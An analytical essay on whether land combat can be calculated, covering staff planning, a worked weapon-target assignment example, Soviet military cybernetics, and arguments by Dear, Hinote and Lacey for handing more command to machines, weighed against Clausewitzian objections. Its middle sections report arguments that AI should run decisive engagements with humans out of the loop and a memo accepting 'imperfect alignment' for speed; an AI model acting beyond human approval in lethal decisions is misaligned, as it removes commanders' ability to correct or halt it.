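# Can land combat be computed? Algorithms, military judgement and the character of war

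## What it means to treat a land battle as a computation

Land combat is fighting for and from the ground, and a modern army does little of it alone. An infantry battalion attacking a village may need aircraft to bomb the far side, satellites to show where the defenders are, and cyber units to disrupt their radios. Militaries call such cooperation between services "joint", so joint land combat is fighting for and from the ground by land forces together with air, sea, space and cyber forces. Armies have always calculated parts of it, such as how long a column takes to reach a crossroads or how many shells a battery fires in a day. Treating the whole battle as a computation goes much further. A program would take in the state of the fight, work out where each possible action leads, and pick the best one. People disagree about how far this can work and, if it does, how much of a commander's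 judgement should be handed to the program.

The US Defense Department has been interested in automating command since at least the 1960s, according to E-International Relations (2022), an academic website. In the 1980s the department's research agency, DARPA, began a decade-long Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed in part to build systems that would process combat data and help commanders make sense of it. Commanders now have less time to decide, because drones and satellites watch the battlefield almost without a break and accurate long-range weapons can hit what they see. The U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026), guidance that the army's vice chief of staff issued in October, says that constant observation and growing lethality compress decision time, so the force has to sense, decide, move and strike faster. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence,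 and Mission Command*, even call "decision advantage", which means seeing the shape of the battle and acting on it before the opponent does, the new theory of victory. Yet the foreword to the October guidance also calls war "a human contest of wills" in which judgement matters.

### How an army decides

Soldiers divide war into levels. At the strategic level, governments set political aims and find the means to achieve them. At the operational level, commanders combine battles and movements into a campaign, and at the tactical level, units fight the battles. War may be computable at one level but not at another, since a gun crew's problem has few variables and lasts seconds, while a campaign lasts months and depends partly on politics. Success at one level also does not guarantee success at another. The U.S. Army warns in its October guidance that tactical success alone is not enough, and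 this applies equally to software that wins engagements.

Above the smallest units, a commander has a staff, and US Army staffs plan using the military decision-making process. The army's definition, reproduced by the military handbook publisher The Lightning Press, describes it as an iterative method for understanding the situation and the mission, developing a course of action and producing a plan or order. A course of action is a candidate plan that states who does what, where, when and why. The process has seven steps. The staff receives the mission, analyses it, develops several courses of action, war-games each of them and compares the results; the commander approves one, and the staff writes the order. The US Marines plan in much the same way. In the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process*, a set of planning aids, courses of action must differ from one another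 and cover all the tasks. The staff then war-games each one against the enemy's likely replies to produce "branches and sequels", which are plans for what to do if events unfold differently and for what comes after.

This already looks like a search done by hand, with very few candidates and a lot of work on each. The U.S. Army's *Military Decision-Making Process*, a handbook written to reverse poor staff performance in training exercises, compares the process to a weapon that needs a crew, because it takes time and training to master. The Center for Army Lessons Learned adds that early mistakes cause more trouble as planning goes on. A headquarters short of time might well want a machine to do some of this work.

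Some parts of a military plan are close to a computer program even before anyone uses a computer. Staffs try to foresee "decision points", moments in the operation when the commander will have to choose, and list the options for each in a decision support matrix. E-International Relations describes these matrices as essentially spreadsheets, with the relevant decision already in the plan if events on the ground meet certain criteria. The difficulty is knowing whether events have met the criteria when reports arrive late and the enemy uses deception.

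Two other models of military action are common in debates about AI. The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target, through identifying it and deciding to strike, to attacking it and assessing the result. It describes one strike, or many in parallel, and leaves out most of what a battalion does in a day. The observe-orient-decide-act loop is broader. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, devised it to explain air combat, and many Western armies have since adopted it. *Observe* means collecting information, *orient* means interpreting it in the light of experience, training and culture, *decide* means selecting a course of action, and *act* means carrying it out. The loop then starts again with observation of the new situation. Boyd held that the side that completes the loop faster gains the advantage and may cause the opponent's loop to collapse. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence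 On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article that follows AI through each step of the loop, treats orientation as the centre of Boyd's theory, although readers often remember only the part about speed. If that reading is right, an army with faster sensors and weapons but a mistaken picture of the enemy will only act on its mistake sooner.

The US Army has its own way of distinguishing calculation from judgement in command. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2012) separated the art of command, "the creative and skillful exercise of authority" through decisions and leadership, from the science of control, by which commanders and staffs regulate forces and keep operations in line with the commander's intent. Its successor, *Mission Command* (2019), no longer defines either term but keeps the contrast. It describes command as more art than science because command involves intangible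 elements that need judgement, and control as more science than art because control deals with things a staff can analyse and measure, such as movement rates, supply consumption, time, distance and the effects of weapons.

This is not necessarily a division between human jobs and machine jobs. The 2019 manual says that control also takes some art, since a commander has to judge what subordinates can do and allow for things going wrong. In its pages on the art of command, the 2012 manual says that commanders decide by comparing options against criteria when there is time, and by recognising a pattern from experience when there is not. Computers have compared options for decades, and machine learning recognises patterns. Calling command an art therefore does not by itself identify what, if anything, prevents a machine from doing it.

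The contrast rests on a claim about war in general. According to the U.S. Army in 2019, war is always an uncertain clash of wills with a political purpose, not a mechanical process that machines or calculations can precisely control. Military writers would call this a claim about the *nature* of war, meaning what they believe is true of all wars. The *character* of war is how people fight in a given period. Drones and targeting software clearly belong to the character of present wars. Whether they could ever change war's nature is more contentious. The distinction matters because a writer can claim a revolution in war's character while insisting that its nature has not changed at all.

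### What the program would need

A program that is to choose actions in a battle needs four things:

1. a description of the situation, such as which units are where, in what condition and with how much ammunition;
2. a rule for how the situation changes when somebody moves or fires;
3. a way of searching among the possible actions, which soon become too many to list;
4. an objective function, the rule by which the program scores outcomes as better or worse.

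The rule of change may give probabilities instead of certainties. Lanchester's equations, which relate each side's losses to the other side's strength, are the best-known attempt at a rule of change for whole forces. All four elements have counterparts in staff work. Mission analysis supplies the description, the war game serves as the rule of change, considering a handful of courses of action is the search, and the commander's criteria for comparing them serve as the objective function. Without an objective function, a program can still produce forecasts, but not a recommendation.

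Both sides in a battle act, so the value of a move depends on how the enemy responds. Each side also sees only part of the field, which makes battle what game theorists call a game of imperfect information. It is closer to poker than to chess, where both players see the whole board. Each side has to choose based on what might be true, while the other tries to mislead it.

For example, a battery might have two guns, with one shot each, and three targets: a tank, a command post and a bridge. Gun 1 has a 0.6 chance of destroying the tank, 0.4 for the command post and 0.9 for the bridge. For gun 2 the chances are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. The commander values the tank at 5, the post at 8 and the bridge at 6. Choosing which target each gun should fire at is a small case of the weapon-target assignment problem, which operations researchers have studied since the 1950s. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for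 the Weapon Target Assignment Problem* (Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues, 2003) states the problem as minimising the expected value of the targets that survive, which is equivalent to maximising the expected value destroyed.

If one gun fires at a target, the expected gain is the target's value times the gun's chance of killing it. If both fire at the same target, it survives only when both miss, so the expected gain is V × (1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)), where V is the target's value and p₁ and p₂ are the guns' kill chances. Firing both guns at the tank therefore gives an expected gain of 5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 4.0. There are nine possible allocations.

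| Gun 1 fires at | Gun 2 fires at | Expected gain, bridge worth 6 | Expected gain, bridge worth −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | Tank | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Tank | Post | 7.0 | **7.0** |
| Tank | Bridge | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Post | Tank | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Post | Post | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Post | Bridge | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| Bridge | Tank | 7.9 | −6.5 |
| Bridge | Post | **9.4** | −5.0 |
| Bridge | Bridge | 5.5 | −9.2 |

The best choice is gun 1 on the bridge and gun 2 on the command post, worth 5.4 + 4.0 = 9.4. Suppose the commander plans to cross the river tomorrow and needs the bridge. The value of destroying it becomes minus 10, and the best choice is now gun 1 on the tank and gun 2 on the post, worth 7.0, although the guns, targets and kill chances have not changed. Even a smaller change would be enough, since gun 1 does better to fire at the tank once the value of destroying the bridge drops below about 3.3. A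 computer can do this arithmetic easily and reliably, but the arithmetic cannot supply the value for the bridge, which comes from the plan for tomorrow and ultimately from the purpose of the campaign.

In mission command, which gives both army manuals their title, a commander states the purpose and leaves subordinates to choose how to achieve it. A lieutenant who knows that the brigade is to cross the river will spare the bridge without being told to, but a program that maximises a table of values will spare it only if somebody has changed the table. Jensen and Kwon think soldiers could one day state their intent to a swarm of machines as they now do to a junior officer, if the algorithm and the soldier share enough points of reference. The machine would then fill in the table, and the commander would need some way to find out what values it had used.

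Even a complete table may not determine which option to choose. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) adds the cost of the weapons as a second objective, and the problem then has no single best answer. In the example with the bridge worth 6, firing gun 1 alone gains 5.4 for one shell and firing both guns gains 9.4 for two, so neither option is better on both counts. A calculation can eliminate every option that is worse on one count and no better on the other. The remaining options form what economists call the Pareto frontier, and somebody has to decide how much a shell is worth in order to choose among them.

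The enemy can also influence the calculation. Suppose the other side builds dummy command posts, and the gunners think there is a 40 per cent chance that this post is a dummy. With the bridge again worth 6, gun 2's shot at the post is now worth 2.4 instead of 4.0. That is less than the 2.5 for a shot at the tank, so the best allocation changes. A dummy can therefore work by raising enough doubt, even if it doesn't fully convince the gunners. An enemy who learns that the battery switches to tanks whenever it suspects a dummy can exploit that too, so the best policy in such games is sometimes to choose partly at random.

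Size is a separate difficulty, since twenty weapons and twenty targets already allow about 10²⁶ allocations. Ahuja and colleagues credit Lloyd and Witsenhausen with proving in 1986 that the general allocation problem is NP-complete. A fast method for every case of it would therefore yield fast methods for a huge family of other hard problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. NP-completeness alone does not show that these problems need exponential time. That claim usually rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, argue that an older and weaker hypothesis remains plausible. The refutation changes nothing for gunners yet, because *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that methods of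 this type gain nothing on the general form of 3-SAT, the logic problem at issue, below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

Weapons can still be allocated well even though the problem is hard in the worst case. In 2003 Ahuja and colleagues could already solve cases with up to 80 weapons and 80 targets exactly, and find almost optimal answers for 200 of each within a few seconds. *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025) gives a few seconds as the time typically available. Most methods therefore settle for a near-optimal answer in time to fire, as Mobility Engineering Technology's *Real-Time Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Static and Dynamic Weapon Target Assignments* reports. The difficulty of the search is thus a weaker objection to computing battles than it sounds, and the 0.6 and the minus 10 are more often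 in doubt.

### Description, prediction and delegation

Arguments about computing combat tend to mix three questions. The first is whether combat can be described, meaning whether the things that decide a battle can be recorded as data. Positions and fuel levels can be. Fatigue, fear and the trust between a captain and a sergeant are harder to record, although a rough proxy may be better than nothing. The second is whether combat can be predicted, meaning whether any rule can turn a description of the battle into at least the probabilities of what happens next. The third is whether combat decisions should be delegated. Data alone can't answer that, because the answer also depends on who bears responsibility, how much harm an error would do and what the alternative is.

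Answering yes to one of these questions does not mean answering yes to the others. A staff might have an excellent picture of both armies and still be unable to predict who will hold the town by Friday. An army might own a program that predicts the effects of strikes better than any officer and still refuse to let it choose which strikes to make. One school of thought relies on this distinction and would have machines make predictions while people make judgements. When missiles arrive in seconds, a commander may let even a moderately accurate machine decide whether to fire, because no person could decide in time.

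Delegation here means letting a machine's output settle a decision, and it comes in degrees. At the lowest degree, the machine only advises: it might show the battery commander all nine allocations with their scores, and the commander may pick any of them or none. Under human approval, the machine selects an allocation and prepares the orders, but the guns do not fire until a person agrees. Under human veto, the guns fire when a countdown ends unless a person stops them. At the highest degree, no person takes part in the individual decision, and people learn of it afterwards. A decision support system is software that sorts information, predicts or recommends, but leaves the formal decision to a person. Most military AI that bears on command is presented as decision support.

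American rules have allowed a range of positions on this scale. E-International Relations pointed out in 2022 that the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons required only "appropriate levels" of human control, a deliberately flexible phrase, and that no rule explicitly banned AI systems from deciding to use force. Army doctrine is firmer about who is responsible for the result. The U.S. Army stated in 2019 that commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility. The manual refers to human subordinates, but it is hard to see why a commander would be less responsible for what a program does.

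The formal degree of delegation may also be a poor guide to what happens in a headquarters. E-International Relations describes a decision as the output of a process, and a system that has filtered the reports and drawn up the options has shaped that output before the commander sees them. An officer who sees only the top-scoring allocation and has ten seconds to approve it holds the same formal power as one who sees all nine and has an hour, but the first officer has in practice delegated far more.

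## The view that combat can be calculated and more of command handed to machines

People who want machines to do more of the commanding usually begin their argument with the military staff. A headquarters already follows a fixed procedure to turn reports into options, and a computer can follow a procedure faster and with fewer mistakes. Keith Dear, a Royal Air Force officer with a doctorate in experimental psychology, traces the idea to early nineteenth-century Prussia, whose general staff he considers an early artificial intelligence made of people. In Addington Word's *Artificial intelligence ‘could be worth a thousand Napoleons’ to the military* (2020), he tells an interviewer that the Prussians, tired of losing, stopped waiting for another Frederick the Great and built headquarters of narrow specialists that could produce "a thousand Napoleons".

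### Soviet military cybernetics

Soviet officers of the 1960s wanted to apply mathematics to command. Rear Admiral K. Zotov, in *The Theory of Logical-Mathematical Research of Military Actions* (1964), proposed using simulation and algorithms to find the best ways of organising, controlling and using forces. He limited the proposal to standard tasks under standard conditions.

The limit made sense because Soviet planners already used norms, which were fixed values for such things as how fast a regiment marches at night or how many shells it takes to suppress a dug-in platoon. A staff could use them to work out the timing and ammunition of an attack without arguing over every number. Planners also used the correlation of forces and means, a ratio of the two sides' strength in which they weighted each type of weapon for quality.

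In an invented example, Red has 300 tanks and Blue has 200 better ones, each worth 1.2 of Red's. Across the whole front the ratio is 300 to 240, or 1.25 to 1, which gives Red only a slight advantage. If Red masses 180 tanks on a sector where Blue has 50, the ratio there becomes 180 to 60, or 3 to 1. On the rest of the front, Red's remaining 120 tanks face Blue tanks worth 180, a ratio of 0.67 to 1. The arithmetic shows how much each concentration weakens Red elsewhere. It can't determine where Red should accept being weak, because that depends on how Blue responds and on the purpose of the attack.

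V. V. Druzhinin and D. S. Kontorov tried to combine this kind of planning with the new sciences of information and control in *Concept, Algorithm, Decision* (Moscow, 1972), which the US Air Force translated. An American intelligence official who reviewed the translation, in the CIA's *Review of Decision (A Soviet View)* (1975), had read no better synthesis of the disciplines that go into a decision. The book covers game theory, pattern recognition and computing, as well as how much people can remember and how fast they can take in information. Its program for an operational decision closely follows the "estimate of the situation" that American officers learned at school. Druzhinin and Kontorov also want staffs to estimate how likely each enemy action is instead of asking what the enemy intends. The reviewer feared that if Soviet commanders worked this way, their "national nervous system"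 would be much superior to the American one.

Druzhinin and Kontorov still left the decision to one man. The reviewer quotes their principle as collective problem-solving for the sake of one-man decision-making, but found this hard to reconcile with the book's ending, which welcomes group thinking "thanks to automation". Other Soviet officers divided the work similarly. In *The Use of Mathematical Methods by Staffs*, an article the CIA circulated in 1976, Engineer Colonel A. Tatarchenko has many staff sections prepare the decision as quickly as possible while the commander and the chief of staff direct them.

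Soviet equipment lagged behind the theory. By 1969 the General Staff Academy had prepared a lecture on automating troop control, which appears in the CIA's *Principles of the Automation and Mechanization of Troop Control* (1976). But when five contributors to a secret Soviet journal discussed OPYT, a system built for this purpose, they generally agreed that it should be used only until a fully integrated system arrived, according to the CIA's *Speeding Up the Automation of Control Processes in Ground Forces Formations* (1976).

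### From staff aids to machine command

The American argument for automated planning began with the drudgery of planning. In 2001 Wass de Czege and Biever called for "a new division of labor between man and machine", in which software would do the straightforward calculations and decision aids would suggest and test courses of action. Ground, Kott and Budd (2016), in *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations*, quote them in support of their own planning program and list mistakes human planners commonly make. Staffs leave some units idle, overcommit others and assign support from units out of range. Officers who wanted a drone watching a target continuously tended to forget the time each aircraft spends on refuelling and maintenance. If a drone can watch for four hours and then needs six to fly home, refuel and return, a continuous watch takes three drones. Once somebody has entered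 these times, a program will account for them in every plan, and this is the part of the case for machines that is easiest to defend.

Dear extends this argument to the part of command that most officers would keep for themselves. In *More Science, Less Art* (2019), he discusses T. E. Lawrence's remark that books can teach nine-tenths of tactics, while the irrational tenth is like a kingfisher flashing across a pool. Dear denies that the last tenth is irrational. He argues that a commander who does something unexpected has either put different odds on the outcomes or reasoned further about what the enemy expects, and could write down the reasoning in either case. He regards what officers call military judgement as a stock of rules of thumb and biases from earlier wars. Nobody can test it while it stays in a senior officer's head, and in a strict hierarchy, questioning the plan seems like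 questioning the officer.

Once the reasoning is on paper, a machine can start to take it over. Dear's example comes from his own trade, intelligence. An officer who receives hundreds of reports on a topic might sort 30 or 40 on a good day and read 10 or 20 closely, whereas a program could go through them all. In *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making* (2019), he predicts that machines will outperform people in one field after another until people take themselves out of the loop. He also expects them to give advice that is correct but hard to explain. *The Science of Information Warfare* (2019), his slides for a defence exhibition that September, calls teams of humans and machines "only a short-term answer".

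His evidence for this last step comes largely from games. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of Go with moves no one had considered. Its AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a computer war game that is much closer to a battle than Go is, with hidden information, long-term planning and a huge number of possible actions, all in real time. In both games, however, the program can play as many matches as its makers can afford, and the software supplies a perfect rule for how the situation changes, which no army has for land combat.

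Dear is not a determinist, though. He blames air-power theorists of the 1990s, who treated the enemy as a body that well-chosen bombs could paralyse, for mistaking this simple picture for the complicated reality in Iraq and Afghanistan. But he thinks the American military overcorrected in 2008, when General James Mattis banned the term "effects-based operations". Under that method, planners had to state the effect they wanted and then estimate the consequences of an attack, including indirect ones. Without it, Dear says, some senior officers no longer felt any need to predict what an attack would do, so they could not learn from being wrong. This is a good argument for checking predictions against results, but a weaker one for handing more of command to machines, since human commanders can check their predictions too.

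Dear's best evidence about war on land concerns counterinsurgency. In 2008 the NATO-led force in Afghanistan relied heavily on an opinion survey that lumped whole regions together. Dear cites later research across 250 villages, which found that aid projects reduced violence only after twelve months of steady work, and only where violence was initially moderate. A commander is unlikely to find such a pattern by instinct. However, finding it takes months of data, and a company commander under fire has only minutes to decide.

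Under recent proposals, machines would do more than sort reports. *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) describes plans for AI agents, programs that pursue goals on their own, to combine intelligence, model threats and run limited decision cycles with a human still in the loop. The contractor Scale AI promises in *Agentic Warfare* that such systems "deliver every option" before the enemy acts. No system could deliver literally every option for a problem of realistic size, but a few good ones would be enough.

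Clint Hinote, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, goes through the decisions a commander makes one by one in *Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams* (2024). He offers his list as hypotheses and expects some of them to be wrong.

| Who decides | Decisions in Hinote's list |
|---|---|
| Human | Going to war; using lethal force in general, including the rules of engagement; stopping early; recognising that an algorithm is misbehaving |
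| Human and machine together | Choosing a strategy or tactic; adopting a change to it |
| Machine, with a human veto | Identifying targets; matching weapons to them |
| Machine | Noticing that conditions have changed; suggesting what to do about it |

Hinote proposes that commanders train these algorithms alongside their staffs through thousands of simulations, then send copies to subordinate headquarters before the fighting starts. When the radios fail, each headquarters would still have a model of what the commander wants, far more detailed than a written order. People would be "inside the loop", correcting the algorithms while the fighting continues. He calls this a new form of mission command. It differs a good deal from the older idea, in which a lieutenant who has read one sentence about tomorrow's crossing can decide to spare a bridge without a model of the general.

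### Lacey and the race for speed

Much of the pressure to hand more of command to machines comes from what rivals might do. China's 2019 defence white paper described war as evolving towards "informationized" warfare, dominated by networks and data, with "intelligent warfare" on the horizon. Chinese military writers also call the latter "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI is used throughout sensing, command and weapons. The American analyst Elsa Kania reported in 2017 that some of them foresaw a singularity on the battlefield, the point at which combat moves too fast for human thought.

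Hill and Gerras (2024), in *Beyond Belief*, think China and Russia have strong motives to let machines make lethal decisions. Both have shrinking working-age populations, both fear an American lead, and authoritarian rulers would like to depend less on soldiers who might turn on them. These are inferences by two American professors. A ruler who distrusts generals may also distrust a program that nobody can explain, and so be less willing to let it make such decisions.

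James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, uses the same notion of a battlefield singularity in *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), an essay in the Small Wars Journal. He claims that in wars after 2030, AI will entirely control military operations, at least in the most decisive early engagements. Any military that keeps humans in the loop, or even on the loop, where they only supervise and can intervene, will in his view lose such wars. He concludes that officers must understand war as deeply as possible.

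Lacey says the American targeting system Smart Maven, with Anthropic's model Claude added, made it possible to carry out over 13,000 strikes in Iran in 38 days. Even on cautious assumptions, he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning models at least as good as people at every cognitive task, by 2035. He also expects it to improve itself without human help. In his scenario, software agents attack and defend networks and satellites within seconds. Thousands of swarms, each with thousands of drones, then probe the enemy, and further swarms exploit what they find. If a swarm of 10,000 drones with ten targets loses 1,000 attacking the first, an agent immediately reassigns some of the rest. A side that paused for a human check would lose its forces while it waited.

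People would still decide whether to start a war, although defences would respond to an attack without waiting for permission. People would also write the commander's intent, which Lacey expects to run to tens of thousands of pages and to be their last order to the system. The third claim follows from this. The decisive battles would be over too soon for officers to learn from them, so officers would have to put everything they know into the intent beforehand. That includes moral limits, because a machine would lack the conscience that earlier plans could rely on human commanders to have.

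Lacey makes all three claims conditional on AGI. He then loosens the condition, arguing that its absence would make little difference to planners, because war is "always and everywhere a matter of mathematical attrition" and because American exercises and simulations hold enough data to train an AI that is general within warfare. The argument then depends on those two premises, and he weakens the one about attrition himself. He concedes that the losing side may refuse to accept defeat, or that both sides may run out of drones and missiles before either wins, and that in both cases the war returns to soldiers holding ground with help from AI. If a side can lose the exchange and still refuse defeat, attrition alone does not decide wars.

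Lacey describes his decisive engagement as "essentially an integrated strike campaign", so his strongest claims cover only part of joint land combat and hardly apply to the infantry who would have to take and hold a town afterwards. He also acknowledges that AGI systems may be brittle in situations outside their training data. An intent of tens of thousands of pages has to cover such situations in advance, down to which bridges the army will need next week.

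### What the Pentagon has ordered

American policy already treats military AI as a race. *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), a memo from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth dated 9 January, orders the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and sets up seven "pace-setting projects". Agent Network is to develop AI agents and experiment with them for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Ender's Foundry is to speed up AI-enabled simulation and link it closely to operations and the development of new systems. Each project has a single accountable leader, reports progress monthly and was to have a first demonstration by its users within six months.

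In the memo, Hegseth also calls for the newest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. Officials will review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI and autonomy. Contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use". Hegseth tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how well a system's behaviour matches what people want from it. Emil Michael, his under secretary for research, says in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* that speed "defines victory in the AI era".

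The memo does not go nearly as far as Lacey. It orders only development and experimentation under Agent Network. But the public text sets no level of human approval for any step of the kill chain, so the project could end up almost anywhere between advice and full delegation. Hegseth also does not argue that battles can be calculated. He urges haste because rivals are moving too.

### Three claims that can come apart

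Arguments for machine command often treat three claims as one: that combat can be calculated, that machines will calculate it better than people, and that competition leaves armies no choice but to hand command to machines. Any one of these can be true even if the other two are false.

Even if combat can be calculated, people might still do the calculating better than machines, at least for now. Soviet staffs could compute march times and force ratios by hand, and a captain who can see the wood the enemy is hiding in can have better information than a program with the right equations. An article in Military Strategy Magazine, drawing on experiments at the US Army War College, expresses doubt that large language models are yet suitable for planning at the operational and strategic levels. This doubt applies to one kind of machine and leaves open whether a campaign can be calculated.

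Machines might also do better than people at something that neither can calculate well. Suppose experienced officers correctly predict who will hold a town 55 times in 100, and a program does so 62 times. The program is clearly better, but it is still wrong more than a third of the time. An army might reasonably prefer the program's forecasts but refuse to risk a brigade on any one of them.

The claim about competition does not depend on the other two. Introducing a podcast on military AI, Rodriguez quotes Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who asked how America would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. Suppose one side makes three decisions for every one the other makes, and 40 per cent of the fast side's decisions are good, against 70 per cent of the slow side's. If bad decisions do no harm, the fast side comes out ahead, with 1.2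 good decisions to 0.7. If a bad decision does as much harm as a good one does good, the fast side scores 3 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.6 and the slow side 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Whether a competitor's speed forces a military to match it therefore depends on how much harm mistakes do, and that may differ greatly between a missile-defence battery and an infantry brigade.

Even if combat can be calculated and machines are better at it, competition may not force armies to hand command to them. An army that plans a river crossing over a week loses little by having people check the plan. Governments can also try to limit the arms race. Hill and Gerras doubt that arms control will stop machines from making lethal decisions, but they think it could still prevent a costly and destabilising race.

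### Are commanders biased, tired and slow?

Every version of the case relies on the weakness of human judgement. Gerras and Hill (2024), in *Meat Versus Machines*, examine that weakness more carefully than most, drawing on research by three psychologists. Gary Klein studied firefighters, nurses and soldiers, and found that they match a situation to one they remember and try another solution only if the remembered one doesn't fit. The best of them are fast and usually right. Paul Meehl compared experts' predictions about patients with those of simple statistical formulas, and the formulas did as well or better. Daniel Kahneman reconciled the two findings by naming three conditions for trusting an expert's intuition, which are an environment regular enough to learn from, repeated practice, and prompt, clear feedback. Gerras and Hill point out that war seldom meets any of these conditions, and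 that it kills many of the people who might have learned from their mistakes.

This seriously weakens the idea of the commander with an unfailing eye. It does much less to support handing command to machines, because a program that learns also needs regularities and feedback. Meehl's formulas could draw on cases with recorded outcomes, whereas major land wars are few, differ from one another and are poorly recorded. Gerras and Hill reply that newer systems learn from very few examples, and that a military AI can survive its errors and learn from them. Most of those errors would have to happen in simulation, where feedback is prompt and clear because the designers wrote the rules. Expertise gained there may not carry over to war, and Hinote expects a "precarious period" when an army first runs such algorithms in a real battle.

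Tiredness is the most straightforward of the three charges. Officers in a headquarters sleep badly for days, while a program checks the thousandth fuel calculation as reliably as the first. Slowness matters a great deal when missiles are in the air, but less to a brigade whose tanks need hours to refuel and move, because even a plan written in one minute can't be carried out until the fuel trucks arrive.

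Algorithms have less of an advantage over human commanders on bias than it may seem, because software can carry the errors of the data and values that people give it and spread them further. A colonel's blind spot endangers one brigade, but Hinote's scheme would put copies of the same algorithm, possibly with the same flaws, in many headquarters. Dear worries that AI could find and exploit the predictable weaknesses of individual commanders. An enemy who found such weaknesses in a widely copied algorithm could exploit them across a whole army at once.

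Hill and Gerras want to settle the question by testing programs against human experts in simulated battles under high uncertainty, where the programs must be "better than the best". This is a fair way to find out whether a machine has won. Their standard for admitting that it cannot win is far more generous to the machine, since they would probably require decades of failure and hundreds of billions of dollars in spending, possibly trillions.

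## The view that war cannot be reduced to calculation

Hill and Gerras would wait decades before conceding that a machine cannot win battles. Many military thinkers already hold that view because they believe the nature of war rules out command by calculation. Some of their arguments, if sound, show that no machine could ever do a commander's job. Others show only that present machines do it badly, and these might not apply to a better machine. An argument can also prove too much by counting against human commanders as well, since if nobody can foresee who will hold a town on Friday, that limits a colonel as much as a program.

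### Friction, chance and the commander's eye

Most of these thinkers start from Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general who fought against Napoleon. In *On War*, he complained that the old "art of war" had dealt only with material things, such as weapons and fortifications. In battle the enemy reacts, and chance affects everything. Clausewitz used the word "friction" for the way small mishaps, such as lost orders and muddy roads, add up until simple tasks become hard. Moral forces, meaning courage, fear and the will to go on, can outweigh numbers. *Complex Problem Solving* quotes a passage from *War and Peace* in which Tolstoy's Prince Andrei makes a similar point. He tells a friend that war is not like chess, because a battalion is sometimes stronger than a division and sometimes weaker than a company.

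A commander needs *coup d'œil*, literally a glance, to cope with all this. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, quote Clausewitz's definition of it as "the rapid discovery of a truth" that an ordinary mind misses or finds only after long reflection. Clausewitz did not think written rules could replace it. He wrote that a general who has to rely on his talent will find himself outside any model and in conflict with it. The blog Chicago Boyz quotes him as saying that what genius does "is the best rule" and that theory can only show why.

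Gallitelli (2025), an Italian army major, applies these ideas to AI planning tools in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*. He draws three principles from Clausewitz: counting forces leaves out morale and the commander, nobody can be certain how the two sides' actions will affect each other, and information in war is often wrong. He cites Ukraine's fierce resistance in February 2022 as something that reasoning from past events could not reliably predict.

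None of this rules out calculation, because probability theory exists to deal with uncertainty. *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security*, a review of programs that learn by trial and error, treats the fog of war as "partial observability", a standard feature of decision problems in which information is missing, late or false. A program can weigh the possibilities by their probability, as with the suspected dummy command post. An insurer does much the same without knowing whose house will burn, but can draw on records of many thousands of similar houses. A general has few similar battles to draw on, and in some combat models a small change in the inputs reverses the result.

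Alloui-Cros (2022), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, counts morale and the will to resist among the things AI cannot compute. An officer cannot compute them either, but estimates them from how many of the enemy surrender and whether their patrols still go out at night. A program could use the same signs, though probably less well for now. Alloui-Cros nevertheless thinks AI could sharpen a general's *coup d'œil*. He cites AlphaZero, a chess program that combined familiar principles in ways no one had thought of. Leading players learned new ways to think about the game from it.

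AlphaZero also weakens Clausewitz's remark about talent. He was attacking rules that people write down in advance, whereas AlphaZero learned to play well by playing against itself, without a manual of good play. His remark therefore counts more against the fixed norms of Soviet planners than against a trained network. He does establish that nobody can predict a battle with certainty and that no manual can replace judgement, but both conclusions apply to every general as well as every possible machine.

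### Does command need a kind of inference that machines lack?

Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen, two scholars of international relations, argue in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023) that the barrier to reducing war to calculation is logical. They rely on the difference between induction, which goes from many cases to a general rule, and abduction, which goes from a puzzling fact to an explanation of it. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) illustrates abduction with a person who comes home to a wet lawn and infers that it has rained. The inference is reasonable but uncertain, because somebody may have run a sprinkler.

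The argument runs as follows:

1. War demands decisions based on abduction, because commanders have to explain events that may have no precedent.
2. Machine learning relies on induction from past data.
3. Neither form of logic can stand in for the other, and more data or computing power will not change this.
4. Machine learning can therefore be of only limited use in command, in tactics as well as in strategy.

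Many critics accept that machines can handle tactics, but Hunter and Bowen do not. Shaheer Ahmad, who restated the argument in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, in April 2026, concedes a little more than they do. He accepts that algorithms suit radars and missile guidance, but not a contest between two political wills. He cites the 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan, in which the two states departed from the expected pattern of escalation and fired surface-to-surface missiles at each other's military infrastructure for the first time. But human analysts had drawn up the escalation models that failed, so the crisis is poor evidence that people foresee such events better than machines do.

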